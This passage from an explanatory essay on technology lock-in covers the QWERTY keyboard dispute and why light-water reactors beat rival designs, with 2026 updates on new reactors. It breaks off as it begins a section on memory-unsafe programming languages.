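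Users can also coordinate. If each person's payoff depends on how many people end up with the same technology, and everyone knows the figures, everyone can see that B will be better and choose it. This argument is weaker than the one about ownership, because people who expect others to choose A will still choose A themselves. With Arthur's figures, a lone user of B gets a payoff of only 4.

Some experimental evidence supports their view. In 2009 the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up laboratory markets to see how often participants would stay with an inferior product. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), by Jane Takes On History, recounts that they found no such cases and decided that the danger lay mostly "in the minds of theorists". But experimenters know which product is inferior because they designed it, while buyers of a new technology often have no way to find out.

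### David's reply and the middle position

David (1999, *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*) answered his critics, above all the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey. She had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David replied that her test was circular, because it assumes that markets would correct any failure. A change that would be profitable for everyone together can be unprofitable for a single company. He had noted in 1985 that employers had little reason to teach typists a skill they could take to another job, which may be why the wartime Navy, rather than a company, tried retraining. He also asked why his side had to prove that losses from lock-in are large, when the critics had never shown that they are small.

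David also thought his critics were testing a claim he had not made. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, he argued that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. He wrote in 1999 that to show path dependence, a historian has to find a moment when several stable paths were open. The historian must then show either that the outcome was an unintended result of many people's choices, or that whoever chose gave little weight to the consequences that matter to us now.

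This is a good defence of path dependence in general, but a weaker one of the 1985 article. David had called QWERTY the wrong system and cited the Navy's figures as evidence, so Liebowitz and Margolis had good reason to check them. Puffert thinks they made too much of a passage shorter than a sentence. But he accepts their main finding about the keyboard, that switching now would cost more than it gained, and agrees that Betamax was not the better format for home users.

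Puffert rejects Liebowitz and Margolis's dismissal of all path dependence that is not third-degree. He argues that remediability is a useful standard for deciding what a government should do but less useful for understanding what happened. People can plan ahead and compete hard and still end up with a worse outcome because they could not foresee enough.

His strongest example is the small coal wagons that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. Research by the historian Scott suggests that larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. But the collieries owned many of the small wagons, and regulations required the railways to carry even antiquated ones at set rates or pay their owners high compensation. Most of the savings would also have come only after a large share of the small wagons had gone. They disappeared after the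 government nationalised the coal industry and the railways following the Second World War. The historian Van Vleck had defended the small wagons because they suited small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from such deliveries. The case comes close to third-degree path dependence, but whether it qualifies depends on what changing the regulations and the ownership would have cost, which Scott did not estimate.

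### A test for a claimed lock-in

The dispute provides a way to test any claim that people are stuck with a worse technology. The test is to establish who knew about the alternative, what they knew and when, whether they could act on it, and what a remedy would have cost, including the cost of organising it.

| Case | What people knew, and who | Cost of a remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboards, 1890s | Manufacturers had a layout designed around common letters, but there is no known trial of it | Low, since there were few trained typists | Unproven |
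| Keyboards, 1950s | Employers had Strong's trial, which favoured QWERTY | Over 100 hours per typist | Staying was sensible |
| Video, late 1970s | Buyers could compare playing times and prices | Low, since few homes had a recorder | The better or equal format won |
| Coal wagons, early 1900s | The economist Thorstein Veblen was criticising them in print by 1915 | New wagons and new property rights, at an unknown total cost | The strongest case for a costly lock-in |

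For keyboards, good evidence came only after a change had become expensive. The test is hardest to apply when nobody developed the losing technology, because such evidence may never come. Arthur suggested that electric cars might have been the better choice if engineers had worked on them since 1900. Liebowitz and Margolis call this hypothetical path dependence and object that nobody can prove or refute it, since it rests on knowledge that people could have gained only by taking the other path. They are right that such a claim can't be proved the way a typing trial could prove one about keyboards. But a loss can be real even if nobody can measure it, and engineers at the time may have left some evidence of what they expected from each design. Nuclear reactors are a case of this kind.

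## Why do most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors?

Engineers' cost estimates in the 1950s did not clearly favour the light-water reactor, which most nuclear power stations now use. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traced its success to the US Navy, which chose it to power submarines and developed it heavily. This gave it a large head start when utilities began to buy reactors, and Cowan argued that it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready. Other historians agree about the head start but disagree about what turned it into dominance and how good a chance the other designs had.

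### Coolants, moderators and the main contenders

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which can split more atoms and keep a chain reaction going, but slow neutrons do this much better than fast ones. Most reactors therefore contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons. They also need a coolant, a fluid that carries the heat away to make steam and drive a turbine.

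| Design | Coolant | Moderator | Fuel | Early home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium | United States |
| Heavy water | Heavy water | Heavy water | Natural uranium | Canada |
| Gas graphite | Carbon dioxide | Graphite | Natural uranium | Britain and France |

Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. It makes up only about one part in 5,000 of natural water, so it is expensive to separate.

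A reactor's moderator largely determines which fuel it can use. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium splits easily. Ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that the reaction dies out unless that share is several times higher, so light-water reactors need enriched uranium. Heavy water and graphite absorb far fewer neutrons, so reactors that use them can run on natural uranium.

Light-water reactors' need for enriched uranium mattered a great deal in the 1950s, because enrichment plants were enormous and the United States had built its own to make bombs. A country without such a plant could run a heavy-water or gas-graphite reactor on natural uranium, but would probably have to buy light-water fuel from the Americans. Operators of heavy-water and gas-graphite reactors could also change the fuel while the reactor was running, which helps in making plutonium for weapons. In the trade magazine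 Nuclear Engineering International, John Lindberg writes that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power.

Light-water reactors come in two versions. In a pressurised-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling, and the hot water heats a separate loop of water to make steam. In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine. Two American companies became the main sellers, Westinghouse of the pressurised version and General Electric (GE) of the boiling version.

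### The Navy's choice

A 1946 law allowed only the US government to possess the material for a reactor, and Congress didn't let private companies own nuclear power stations until 1954. For those eight years, the government was the only American customer for a working reactor, and the Navy had a pressing use for one. Diesel submarines need air for their engines. The Navy was working on submarines that recycled their exhaust and on others that drew air through a snorkel, but a reactor needs no air.

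According to Cowan, Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, chose light water before researchers had finished studying the rival coolants, gas and liquid metal. This was a reasonable choice for a submarine, because a light-water reactor is compact, engineers already knew how to handle hot water under pressure, and the cost of the electricity hardly mattered.

Westinghouse built the light-water reactor for the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, which went to sea in 1955. GE built a reactor cooled by liquid sodium for the *Seawolf*. The reactor leaked, and the Navy replaced it with a light-water one. The Navy also brought a third company, Combustion Engineering, into the light-water field by having it build a reactor for another submarine, the *Tullibee*.

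One bad prototype is weak evidence against a design, as the example of the planner with eight plants showed, but it can be enough to end work on that design. Some people in the industry worried about this at the time. At a United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, Christopher Hinton, who ran Britain's reactor-building programme, recalled that an early high-pressure steam engine had blown up, killing eight men and setting back the development of steam engines by many years.

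The first civilian station also came out of the Navy's programme. The Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb in 1949, and the American government wanted to show quickly that it led in peaceful uses too. Rickover was working on a reactor for an aircraft carrier, and when it seemed the government might shelve the project, he proposed a civilian power station as a fallback that would produce useful information for any later carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear research, wanted to do more research first, but lost the argument. The station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began operating in 1957 with a pressurised-water reactor.

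By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had another 33 under construction. Westinghouse and GE had also completed or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe. Utilities could therefore buy light-water reactors from companies whose engineers had already built many of them and had gained much of that experience at the Navy's expense.

### What engineers expected

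Cowan reports that in 1954 Theodore Stern summarised studies estimating the cost of electricity from several types of reactor. Few power reactors had operated by then, so the studies relied mostly on calculations and small experiments. The estimates below are in mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour.

| Design | Estimated cost of electricity |
|---|---|
| Light water (boiling) | 6.4 |
| Fast breeder | 6.5 |
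| Light water (pressurised) | 6.8 |
| Sodium graphite | 10.3 |

A fast breeder has no moderator and can produce more fuel than it uses. A sodium-graphite reactor uses liquid sodium as the coolant and graphite as the moderator.

J. A. Lane's 1957 evaluation compared seven reactor types, including gas graphite and two variants of light water. Light water was among the cheapest, but the fast breeder cost almost the same. Stern warned that such studies were so rough that even the gap between the cheapest and most expensive designs might mean nothing. In light water's defence, Cowan points out that its cost estimates assumed rather small stations, at a time when people in the industry were very confident that larger ones would save money. Estimates this uncertain couldn't have settled the choice of reactor.

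The experts also tended to favour the designs their employers worked on. In 1957 the magazine *Nucleonics* held a debate on natural versus enriched uranium. W. B. Lewis of Atomic Energy of Canada defended natural uranium, which Canada's heavy-water reactors used, and W. E. Shoupp of Westinghouse defended enriched uranium. J. R. Menke, who sided with Lewis, was president of the Nuclear Development Corporation, which was involved in an AEC project for a sodium-cooled heavy-water reactor.

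On this evidence, the Americans did not knowingly choose a worse technology. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the early choice was at most second-degree path dependence, in which people make a choice they later regret but couldn't have known to avoid. They might have learned more by waiting, as the AEC had wanted to do before Shippingport.

### Subsidies in Europe

In the late 1950s six European countries, including France but not Britain, formed an atomic energy community called Euratom. France was the only member with its own reactor technology, and saw Euratom partly as a way to spread gas-graphite reactors across Europe. But the United States offered subsidies for reactors in Euratom countries, but only for types that had been tested in the United States, which gave a considerable advantage to Westinghouse, GE and their European subsidiaries.

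Cowan describes a feedback between Europe and America. European countries were willing to buy light-water reactors instead of their own technology, and American utilities took that as a sign that the reactors were good. The utilities then ordered many light-water stations, which Europeans took as a sign of a breakthrough. Each group was learning from the other's decisions, although neither had much experience with the stations themselves.

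### Thirteen stations at a loss

In December 1963 a New Jersey utility announced that it would buy a boiling-water station from GE, to be built at Oyster Creek, and that the station's electricity would be cheaper than electricity from coal. GE promised a price of 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60 percent below the figure the AEC had given the year before. The contract was "turnkey", meaning that GE fixed the price and would pay for any overrun. Westinghouse soon made similar offers.

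In *Innovation Pathway Study*, a history prepared for the US Department of Energy, Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016) count 13 turnkey stations, or 14 including one whose contract capped the price instead of fixing it. Both companies lost a lot of money on them and stopped making such offers in mid-1966. Utilities ordered another 44 stations in the next year and a half, this time paying whatever the stations turned out to cost.

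Irvin Bupp, who had worked for the AEC, and Jean-Claude Derian, who had worked for its French equivalent, described this rush in *Light Water: How the Nuclear Dream Dissolved* (1978). According to *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, a major theme of the book is that engineers settled on one technology too early and then scaled it up too fast. Bupp and Derian argued that utilities accepted the turnkey sales as proof that nuclear power was commercially viable, although the prices were not based on any experience of building such stations. The Texas Observer (1979), reporting their account, described the first sale as "hype, but it worked".

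Utilities ordered reactors far ahead of operating experience. In 1968 the reactors they ordered had an average capacity of 926 megawatts, while the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year had a capacity of 200. The first full-scale commercial stations didn't start until the end of the decade. By then, as Gillespie and colleagues found, utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, and about 45 utilities had ordered or built a reactor before Oyster Creek produced any commercial power.

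Demand for electricity was growing by about 7 percent a year, so utilities had to keep ordering stations of some kind. They also learned very little from each other. A turnkey price showed what GE was willing to charge, but not what the station cost to build, and GE absorbed the difference. The later buyers seem to have treated the price as the cost.

The learning by using in Cowan's account requires working stations, but in 1966 and 1967 most of the stations that were supposed to have improved through use had not been built. Each order did make buyers more confident that light water would prevail and that other people had checked the figures. Bupp and Derian stressed these expectations, while Cowan put more weight on the Navy's early development. Cowan noted that they too attributed light water's dominance to its early acceptance in the United States and rapid spread to Europe. The Navy's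 experience mostly explains light water's lead up to about 1963, and expectations mostly explain the rush of orders that followed.

Atomic Insights also disagrees with Bupp and Derian about the industry's optimism. It argues that much of this optimism was technically justified and that Bupp and Derian underestimated the resistance of fossil-fuel companies. This bears more on why nuclear power disappointed its supporters than on why light water beat the other reactors.

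### Why France and Britain gave in

France last sold a gas-graphite station abroad in 1967, to Spain, and abandoned the design for light water in 1969. Other European attempts came too late to attract buyers. Sweden completed a 10-megawatt heavy-water reactor in 1964, but it closed ten years later. France and Britain each started up a larger heavy-water prototype in 1967, when American utilities were already ordering light-water stations by the dozen.

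Britain resisted light water for another decade. It developed an advanced version of its gas-cooled reactor, and then a type that used heavy water as the moderator and boiling ordinary water as the coolant. In 1962 nuclear officials thought this second type had more potential for development than light water, and a 1971 assessment called it the best of American, Canadian and British technologies. Britain nevertheless chose light water in the late 1970s, and kept to that decision after reconsidering it in the 1980s.

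According to Bupp and Derian, Canada's heavy-water reactor was the only potential competitor to light-water reactors left on the world market by the end of 1975. Atomic Insights quotes them as saying that Britain and France had worked on gas-graphite reactors for 15 years, so both governments had been willing to support an alternative. But each was supporting a small national programme, while light-water suppliers could spread their development costs over orders from many countries.

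### Did experience make light water cheaper?

Researchers found learning effects in light-water reactors. Martin Zimmerman estimated in 1982 that completing the first station lowered the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and completing the second lowered it by another 4 percent. W. E. Mooz examined construction costs for the RAND Corporation in 1978, and in 1979 Paul Joskow and G. A. Rozanski studied how plants became more reliable in operation. Cowan used all three studies as evidence that experience gave light-water reactors a growing advantage.

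Zimmerman's figures suggest that this advantage was limited, at least in construction. If the first station brought a gain of 12 percent and the second only 4, a rival design might have caught up after one or two full-size stations. Someone would still have had to pay for those stations while the light-water suppliers were selling theirs below cost. Nuclear Engineering International reports that operating experience helped reactors of several families, not only light-water ones, produce closer to their full capacity.

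Utilities saw little of these savings, because costs rose. On average, stations finished after 1975 took more than twice as long to build as those finished before, and stations finished after 1985 cost more than three times as much as earlier ones. Gillespie and colleagues discuss several likely causes. Regulators demanded more safety equipment, especially after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and builders had to change stations already under construction. Many buyers were also new to nuclear power, and 31 of the 61 utilities that bought reactors bought only one.

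Size was another problem. Based on the US Energy Information Administration's 1986 cost analysis, a reactor of twice the capacity would have cost about 33 percent less per kilowatt if it had taken the same time to build. But it took about 66 percent longer, and with the cost of that delay included, it cost about 25 percent more per kilowatt than the smaller one. The utilities that jumped from 200 to 926 megawatts in search of economies of scale may therefore have made their electricity more expensive.

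The same analysis found no statistically reliable saving from hiring a more experienced construction contractor. It did find that the first or only reactor at a site cost about 41 percent more per kilowatt than later reactors there. Some of this difference must come from sharing roads, buildings and permits. A saving limited to one site does not help other utilities, and half of the utilities never built a second reactor.

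Experience may still have helped even though costs rose. Zimmerman estimated the effect of experience separately from other changes, and stricter rules would probably have raised the cost of rival reactors too. But the rising costs make it hard to say how large light water's advantage was. If that advantage had depended only on falling construction costs, it would have been weaker than Cowan's account suggests.

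### The American trials of other designs

Gillespie and colleagues give a more favourable account of the choice, in which the AEC tried other designs as well as the Navy's. From 1955 it ran a programme to help utilities and manufacturers build demonstration stations. Light water performed best, and the AEC narrowed its support accordingly.

| Station | Design | Year of start or completion | What happened |
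|---|---|---|---|
| Hallam, Nebraska | Sodium graphite | 1962 | Equipment failures, and the AEC dropped the design in 1964 |
| Piqua, Ohio | Organic liquid as coolant and moderator | 1963 | Long delay before the first chain reaction, and the AEC ended support that year |
| Fermi 1, Michigan | Fast breeder | 1963 | Core meltdown in 1966 |
| Carolinas-Virginia Tube Reactor | Heavy water | 1963 | Delays and operating problems |
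| Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania | High-temperature gas-cooled | 1967 | Started after the turnkey offers had ended |

When GE made its first turnkey offer in 1963, the light-water stations at Dresden and Yankee Rowe had been running since 1959 and 1961. A utility that wanted a reactor would have been unwise to order any other kind. This is a strong objection to the claim that light water won only because nobody tried the alternatives.

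The trials were not equal, though. Most rivals got only one demonstration station, and several of their problems came from how that station was built. Hallam differed significantly from the small sodium reactor whose success it was meant to repeat. The AEC went ahead with the Fermi breeder before the licensing hearings were over, although an experimental breeder had suffered a meltdown in 1955 and the AEC's safety advisers wanted more research. Light water had failures too. Pathfinder, a boiling-water station designed to superheat its steam inside the reactor, never entered commercial operation, but the AEC could attribute that to the superheater because plenty of other boiling-water reactors were working.

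We can also learn very little from the trials about gas graphite, the main rival in Europe. Gillespie and colleagues list no American experimental gas-cooled power reactor before 1969, by which time utilities had ordered dozens of light-water reactors. The first heavy-water reactor on their list dates from 1960, seven years after the *Nautilus* prototype reactor. Sodium did start early, as a sodium-cooled reactor was the first to generate electricity, in 1951, but the Navy later stopped using it.

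So both accounts are partly right. The AEC had good reason in 1963 to prefer light-water reactors to the available alternatives, but those alternatives were less developed partly because the Navy had spent a decade working on light water.

### Chance, the state and the sellers

Chance had the most influence at the beginning. For electricity supply, it was an accident that the first large customer for reactors wanted them for submarines. The timing of Rickover's decision, the leaks in the *Seawolf* and the threat to the carrier project also had nothing to do with which reactor would make the cheapest electricity. Rickover's choice meets David's test for path dependence, because he was choosing an engine for a warship and gave little weight to the consequences for power stations.

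But a few large organisations, most of them part of the American government, made the decisions that counted. Arthur's model, in which many independent buyers choose one after another, is therefore a poor description of what followed. The government paid for the Navy's reactors, owned the enrichment plants, ran the demonstration programme and offered the subsidies in Europe. It was more like Cowan's planner, who has to experiment and can abandon a good design after bad results, though it was less careful than that planner because the Navy and the AEC were pursuing different goals.

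Some government help applied to every type of reactor but in practice went mostly to light water, because that was what utilities were buying. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, for example, limited what the owner of any nuclear station would have to pay after an accident. GE and Westinghouse had told Congress that they were unwilling to sell commercial reactors without such protection. The lowest estimate that Gillespie and colleagues use for the value of the limit is about $14 billion up to 2005, more than the $12.7 billion the AEC spent on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972 (both in 2010 dollars).

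The sellers mattered most after 1963. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the owner of a better technology can rescue it by paying the first adopters. GE and Westinghouse did pay them, by taking losses on the turnkey stations, but the technology they subsidized was already ahead. Nobody with comparable money was doing the same for gas graphite or heavy water in the American market. Whether or not light water was worse, the case shows that subsidies from a technology's owner can strengthen a lead as easily as overcome one.

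Light water would probably have won in the United States even without the turnkey offers, because it was the only type with several working stations there. But it would have won more slowly, and utilities might have seen real construction costs before ordering 70 gigawatts. The offers may have made more difference in Europe, where gas graphite was a working alternative and the sudden wave of American orders made it look outdated.

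The pace of orders also limited the time another type of reactor had to enter the market. Between 1963 and 1975, utilities ordered every commercial reactor in the American fleet that Gillespie and colleagues studied. They ordered only nine more by 2000 and cancelled all of them. General Atomic, an American company that had worked on the Peach Bottom reactor, won orders for large gas-cooled reactors in the early 1970s, but the utilities cancelled those too. Cowan notes that three of the six utilities involved were also planning light-water stations and went ahead with them.

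Regulation has since made it harder for other designs to enter the market. Lindberg points out in Nuclear Engineering International that licensing rules developed alongside light-water reactors, so a company with another design has to meet rules written with light water in mind. He thinks this is a particular problem in countries that follow the detailed American approach.

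## Were the rejected reactor designs better or safer?

Light water's head start harmed electricity customers only if another design would have served them better. Cowan wrote that light water was generally considered inferior to its rivals, and he cited evidence about accidents and costs. The evidence about accidents has held up better than the evidence about costs.

### What happens when the coolant escapes

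A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because the fragments of the split atoms are still decaying. This decay heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power at first and about 1.5 percent an hour later. If the coolant escapes, how fast the core heats up depends on how much material there is to absorb the heat. Light-water cores have a high power density: they produce a lot of heat in a small space, which suited submarines. Gas-graphite and heavy-water cores are much bulkier for the same output.

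One hour after shutdown, a reactor that ran at 3,000 megawatts of heat still makes about 45 megawatts of decay heat. If all of that goes into 100 tonnes of uranium fuel, the temperature rises by about 90°C a minute. If it spreads through 2,000 tonnes of graphite, the temperature rises by less than 1°C a minute. Real accidents are more complicated, but a bulky core can give the operators hours to respond instead of minutes. At Three Mile Island in 1979 and at Fukushima in 2011, the chain reaction had already stopped, and the fuel melted because the decay heat could not escape.

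Cowan's other safety argument is about the vessel that holds the core. A light-water reactor has one thick steel vessel, and emergency cooling might not cope if it broke suddenly. Canadian heavy-water reactors instead have hundreds of separate pressure tubes, and the later British gas reactors have concrete vessels held together by many steel cables. One tube or cable can fail while the others hold. In 1983 a pressure tube split at Pickering, a heavy-water station in Ontario, and the operators shut the reactor down safely.

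Light water has an inherent advantage too. Its coolant is also its moderator, so the chain reaction stops if the reactor loses its water. In the Canadian design, the moderator sits in a separate tank and the reaction speeds up slightly when the coolant boils, so the reactor needs very fast shutdown systems. The Chernobyl reactor, which combined graphite with boiling water in pressure tubes, had the same weakness in a far more dangerous form, and in 1986 its power surged out of control. The safety of a graphite core therefore depends largely on the coolant used with it.

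Light-water designers also closed part of the safety gap. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies* (1992) compared ten proposed designs, seven of them light-water. Westinghouse had cut the power density of one large reactor by 15 to 20 percent to widen its safety margin. GE had removed the large openings below the core of another, making a broken pipe less likely to uncover the fuel. Two medium-sized light-water designs relied on gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling, as the gas-cooled and sodium-cooled proposals did. The committee did not independently check the vendors' data, so the comparison shows what designers thought possible rather than how the reactors would have behaved.

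### Cost and reliability

According to Cowan, heavy-water reactors ran at an average of 73 percent of capacity, against 63 percent for light-water reactors. Refuelling could explain the whole gap, because a light-water reactor has to stop for new fuel while a heavy-water reactor refuels as it runs. A light-water reactor that stops for six weeks a year loses 11.5 percent of its possible output. One estimate put the cost of electricity from the heavy-water station at Pickering at about 75 percent of the cost from a comparable light-water station.

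Heavy-water and gas-graphite stations cost more to build, however. A Canadian reactor needs hundreds of tonnes of heavy water, and a bulky core needs a bigger vessel and building. Low power density gives operators more time to respond in an accident but raises construction costs, which matter most to a utility that borrows at high interest.

Light water's reliability also improved. American light-water reactors have averaged about 90 percent of capacity since the early 2000s. Ontario's utility spent years replacing pressure tubes at Pickering and announced in 1997 that it would temporarily close seven of its oldest reactors. The ranking in Cowan's figures reversed within about fifteen years of his article. This is a good reason to distrust any single decade, including the present one, as a basis for comparing reactor types.

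Gas cooling had a worse record. Britain's prototype advanced gas-cooled reactor, at Windscale, produced 32 megawatts and worked well. In 1965 Britain ordered 600-megawatt versions for Dungeness B, each with nearly nineteen times the prototype's output, and construction started before the detailed design was finished. The station first supplied electricity in 1983. The American jump from 200 to 926 megawatts, which also went badly, was less than fivefold.

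The American attempt was Fort St. Vrain, a 330-megawatt helium-cooled station in Colorado. The fuel performed well, but water kept leaking into the reactor from the bearings of its helium circulators, and the station produced only about 15 percent of its possible output before its owner closed it in 1989. Nobody built a second or third station, which might have had better bearings.

The best evidence for light water comes from France. After abandoning gas graphite, it had 58 pressurised-water reactors running by the early 2000s, which supplied about three-quarters of its electricity. No country has done as much with another design. But a single state-owned utility ordered the reactors in a few standard versions, and that approach would probably have helped gas graphite as well. South Korea is a more direct comparison because it has operated both light-water reactors and four Canadian-type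 heavy-water ones. Every reactor it has completed since 1999 is light-water. Its engineers knew both types well, though by then light water also had the larger domestic supply industry.

### The molten-salt reactor

Many advocates of other designs now favour the molten-salt reactor, whose fuel is dissolved in a hot liquid salt that also carries away the heat. Morgan (2026) gives the arguments for its safety in *The Forgotten Fuel That Could Power Shipping’s Future*. The salt stays at atmospheric pressure, so there is no high-pressure water to burst a pipe. If the salt overheats, it expands, which slows the reaction. In an emergency, a plug of frozen salt melts and the fuel drains into a tank below.

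Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a small reactor of this kind from 1965 to 1969. Morgan says it operated for more than 15,000 hours, roughly two-fifths of the time between its first chain reaction and final shutdown, which is respectable for an experiment. But the reactor made only about 8 megawatts of heat and no electricity, and it never turned thorium into fuel, the programme's long-term purpose.

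The AEC ended its molten salt work in the 1970s, mainly because it had committed its breeder budget to sodium-cooled reactors. Supporters of molten salt consider the decision political. Critics reply that the technical problems were real. An AEC review in 1972 listed cracks in the metal that held the salt, radioactive hydrogen passing through hot pipe walls, and the need for a chemical plant beside every reactor. In 1994, workers at Oak Ridge found that uranium had moved from the stored salt into the old reactor's pipework. Both sides have a point. The sodium breeder also had serious problems, as the Fermi meltdown showed, but it had far more money and more engineers.

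China worked on a thorium molten-salt reactor in the 1970s but gave it up for pressurised water because its industry could not yet build the molten-salt design, according to *从零起步 他在“无人区”拓荒未来核能*, a newspaper profile of the present project's director by 郭 and 许 (2026). It resumed work in 2011, starting from declassified Oak Ridge documents, some of which did not suit Chinese industry. In the summer of 2023, just before the first fuelling, salt froze and blocked the pipes. The reactor, in the Gansu desert, started its first chain reaction that October and reached full power in June 2024.

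钛媒体's *中国商用钠冷快堆CFR1000完成标准设计* (2026), a news item on the Chinese energy administration's annual nuclear report, adds that the reactor has converted thorium into uranium fuel. Oak Ridge never did this, but the Chinese reactor produces only 2 megawatts of heat. The team plans a 10-megawatt reactor next and one of about 100 megawatts by around 2035, which are much smaller steps than Britain took with gas-cooled reactors. A Taiwanese report, 愛傳媒's *大陸發展下一代核電 全球首座釷基熔鹽實驗堆 2035年前拚百MW示範發電* (2026), says corrosion remains the main difficulty. The salt runs at 600 to 700°C under radiation. The developers claim that a new nickel alloy corrodes much more slowly, but only a large plant can show whether parts will last for decades. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to 郭 and 许, the team had an early rule against publishing papers.

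### The alternatives in late 2026

Light-water reactors make up more than four-fifths of the world's roughly 440 power reactors, and most of the rest are heavy-water. The most important newcomer is a Chinese station at Shidao Bay, which entered commercial operation in December 2023. It generates about 200 megawatts of electricity from two helium-cooled reactors that hold their fuel in graphite balls. Earlier that year, engineers switched off the cooling of each reactor while it was producing 200 megawatts of heat, and both cooled down without any emergency system. These tests are the best evidence that the slow-heating argument holds in a real power station. They apply only to small reactors, because a large core cannot lose heat through its walls fast enough.

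In the United States, several companies have moved from proposals to permits or construction.

| Project | Coolant | Electrical output | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer 1, Wyoming (TerraPower) | Sodium | 345 MW | Under construction since April, completion planned for 2031 |
| Hermes 1, Tennessee (Kairos Power) | Molten salt, with solid fuel | None | Under construction |
| Hermes 2, Tennessee (Kairos Power) | Molten salt, with solid fuel | Demonstration plant | Ground broken in April |
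| Long Mott, Texas (Dow and X-energy) | Helium | Four reactors of 80 MW | Permit issued in November, no decision to build |

*A Historic First* (POWER, 2026) reports that Kemmerer's permit, issued in March, was the first in over 40 years for a commercial design other than light water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, argued that because the sodium is at low pressure, nothing would drive radioactive material out of the plant. It also stressed that the permit does not approve the design and that the station will need a separate operating licence. *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the main contractor, Bechtel, left in September and that TerraPower will have to put the contract out to bid again. TerraPower says the 2031 date has not changed, according to *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear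 power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026).

The reactors planned for Texas would use fuel particles coated to trap radioactive material even at very high temperatures. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that, as a result, the emergency planning zone is expected to be 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for a conventional light-water station. That would be a large practical advantage, but Dow's board has not yet approved construction and will consider only a preliminary investment decision in 2027.

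Kairos is working in smaller stages. World Nuclear News' *Kairos completes first phase of testing in ETU 3 reactor mockup* (2026) describes an electrically heated prototype that pumped salt for more than 2,000 hours. The company then turned to Hermes 1, which will make no electricity and is meant to inform Hermes 2. Four other small reactors achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction between 4 June and 4 July, after a presidential order set a target of three. Aalo built one of them, and its president says in POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026) that physics was never the hardest problem, so the results are little evidence about cost.

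Licensing rules now seem a smaller obstacle than Lindberg suggested. The NRC took 18 months to review the Texas application and slightly less to complete Kemmerer's technical review, using a framework that is not specific to light-water reactors. Its review of a small light-water reactor for the Tennessee Valley Authority at Clinch River took 14 months, according to the NRC (2026). The difference of about four months is minor in a decade-long project, though this comparison excludes the years companies spend preparing an application for an unfamiliar design.

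### Why nobody can prove that light water was worse

Suppose, using invented figures, that electricity from light water costs 100 after 384 reactors and electricity from a rival design costs 140 after six. The rival would have to double its number of reactors six times to reach 384. If each doubling cut its cost by 10 percent, its electricity would end up at 74, cheaper than light water's. With a 5 percent cut it would end up at 103, and with no learning it would stay at 140. Which design is better on cost therefore depends on a learning rate that nobody can measure without building the reactors. Light water's rate is a poor guide because its construction costs rose.

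A design can also look better than it is because it has little operating experience. If a reactor type suffers a serious accident once in 5,000 years of operation, there is a 90 percent chance that its first 500 years will pass without one. By 1992 light-water reactors had run for thousands of reactor-years, so their faults were well known. Rickover complained in 1953 that reactors on paper are always simple, cheap and quick to build, while real ones are late and expensive.

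Buyers understandably preferred designs whose faults they already knew. American utilities wanted the next generation of light-water reactors to need no prototype, according to their list of requirements, which the National Research Council reproduced. Only a technology with many plants already running could meet that requirement.

### How far the reactor case passes the test

| Period | What people knew, and who | Cost of a remedy |
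|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Engineers had rough estimates that put light water among the cheapest designs | Fairly low: more demonstration stations and a few years' delay |
| Around 1970 | Britain, Canada and France had working rivals, but none with a clear overall advantage | Several full-size stations, and subsidies to match the American sellers' |
| 1980s | Utilities could see that heavy water was running more reliably | High, and American utilities had stopped ordering reactors of any kind |
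| 2026 | The Shidao Bay tests support the safety case for small gas-cooled reactors, but no new design has a long cost record | Probably billions of dollars and a decade or more for each design |

The reactor case counts as path dependence because of the Navy's role, but not as third-degree path dependence, the kind that people could have remedied at a worthwhile cost. No one had good evidence at any date in the table that another design was better overall. Heavy water reactors came closest in the 1980s, but their advantage did not last.

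The most likely real loss from rejecting these designs was in safety. Bulky cores heat up more slowly, and engineers knew this early. But a utility would have gained little by paying extra for slower heating, because the Price-Anderson Act already limited its liability. Buyers might therefore have undervalued safety even if no design had had a head start, so the loss cannot be blamed entirely on lock-in.

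The evidence is still weaker than for Britain's coal wagons. Scott could estimate the savings from larger wagons because railways were already running them elsewhere. A similar comparison for reactors would need a rival fleet with decades of operation and its own record of costs and accidents. Only heavy-water reactors come close to meeting that standard.

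## Why is so much software still written in languages that allow memory errors?

Nobody could compare light-water reactors fairly with their rivals, because too few of the rivals had been built. Programming languages allow a better comparison. Google has written millions of lines of the Android operating system, both in older languages that allow memory errors and in a newer one that prevents most of them, and it has counted the security flaws in each.

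The old languages are C, which dates from the early 1970s, and C++, a later extension of it. Most operating systems and web browsers are written largely in C and C++, as is much of the software in routers and cars.

### What a memory error is

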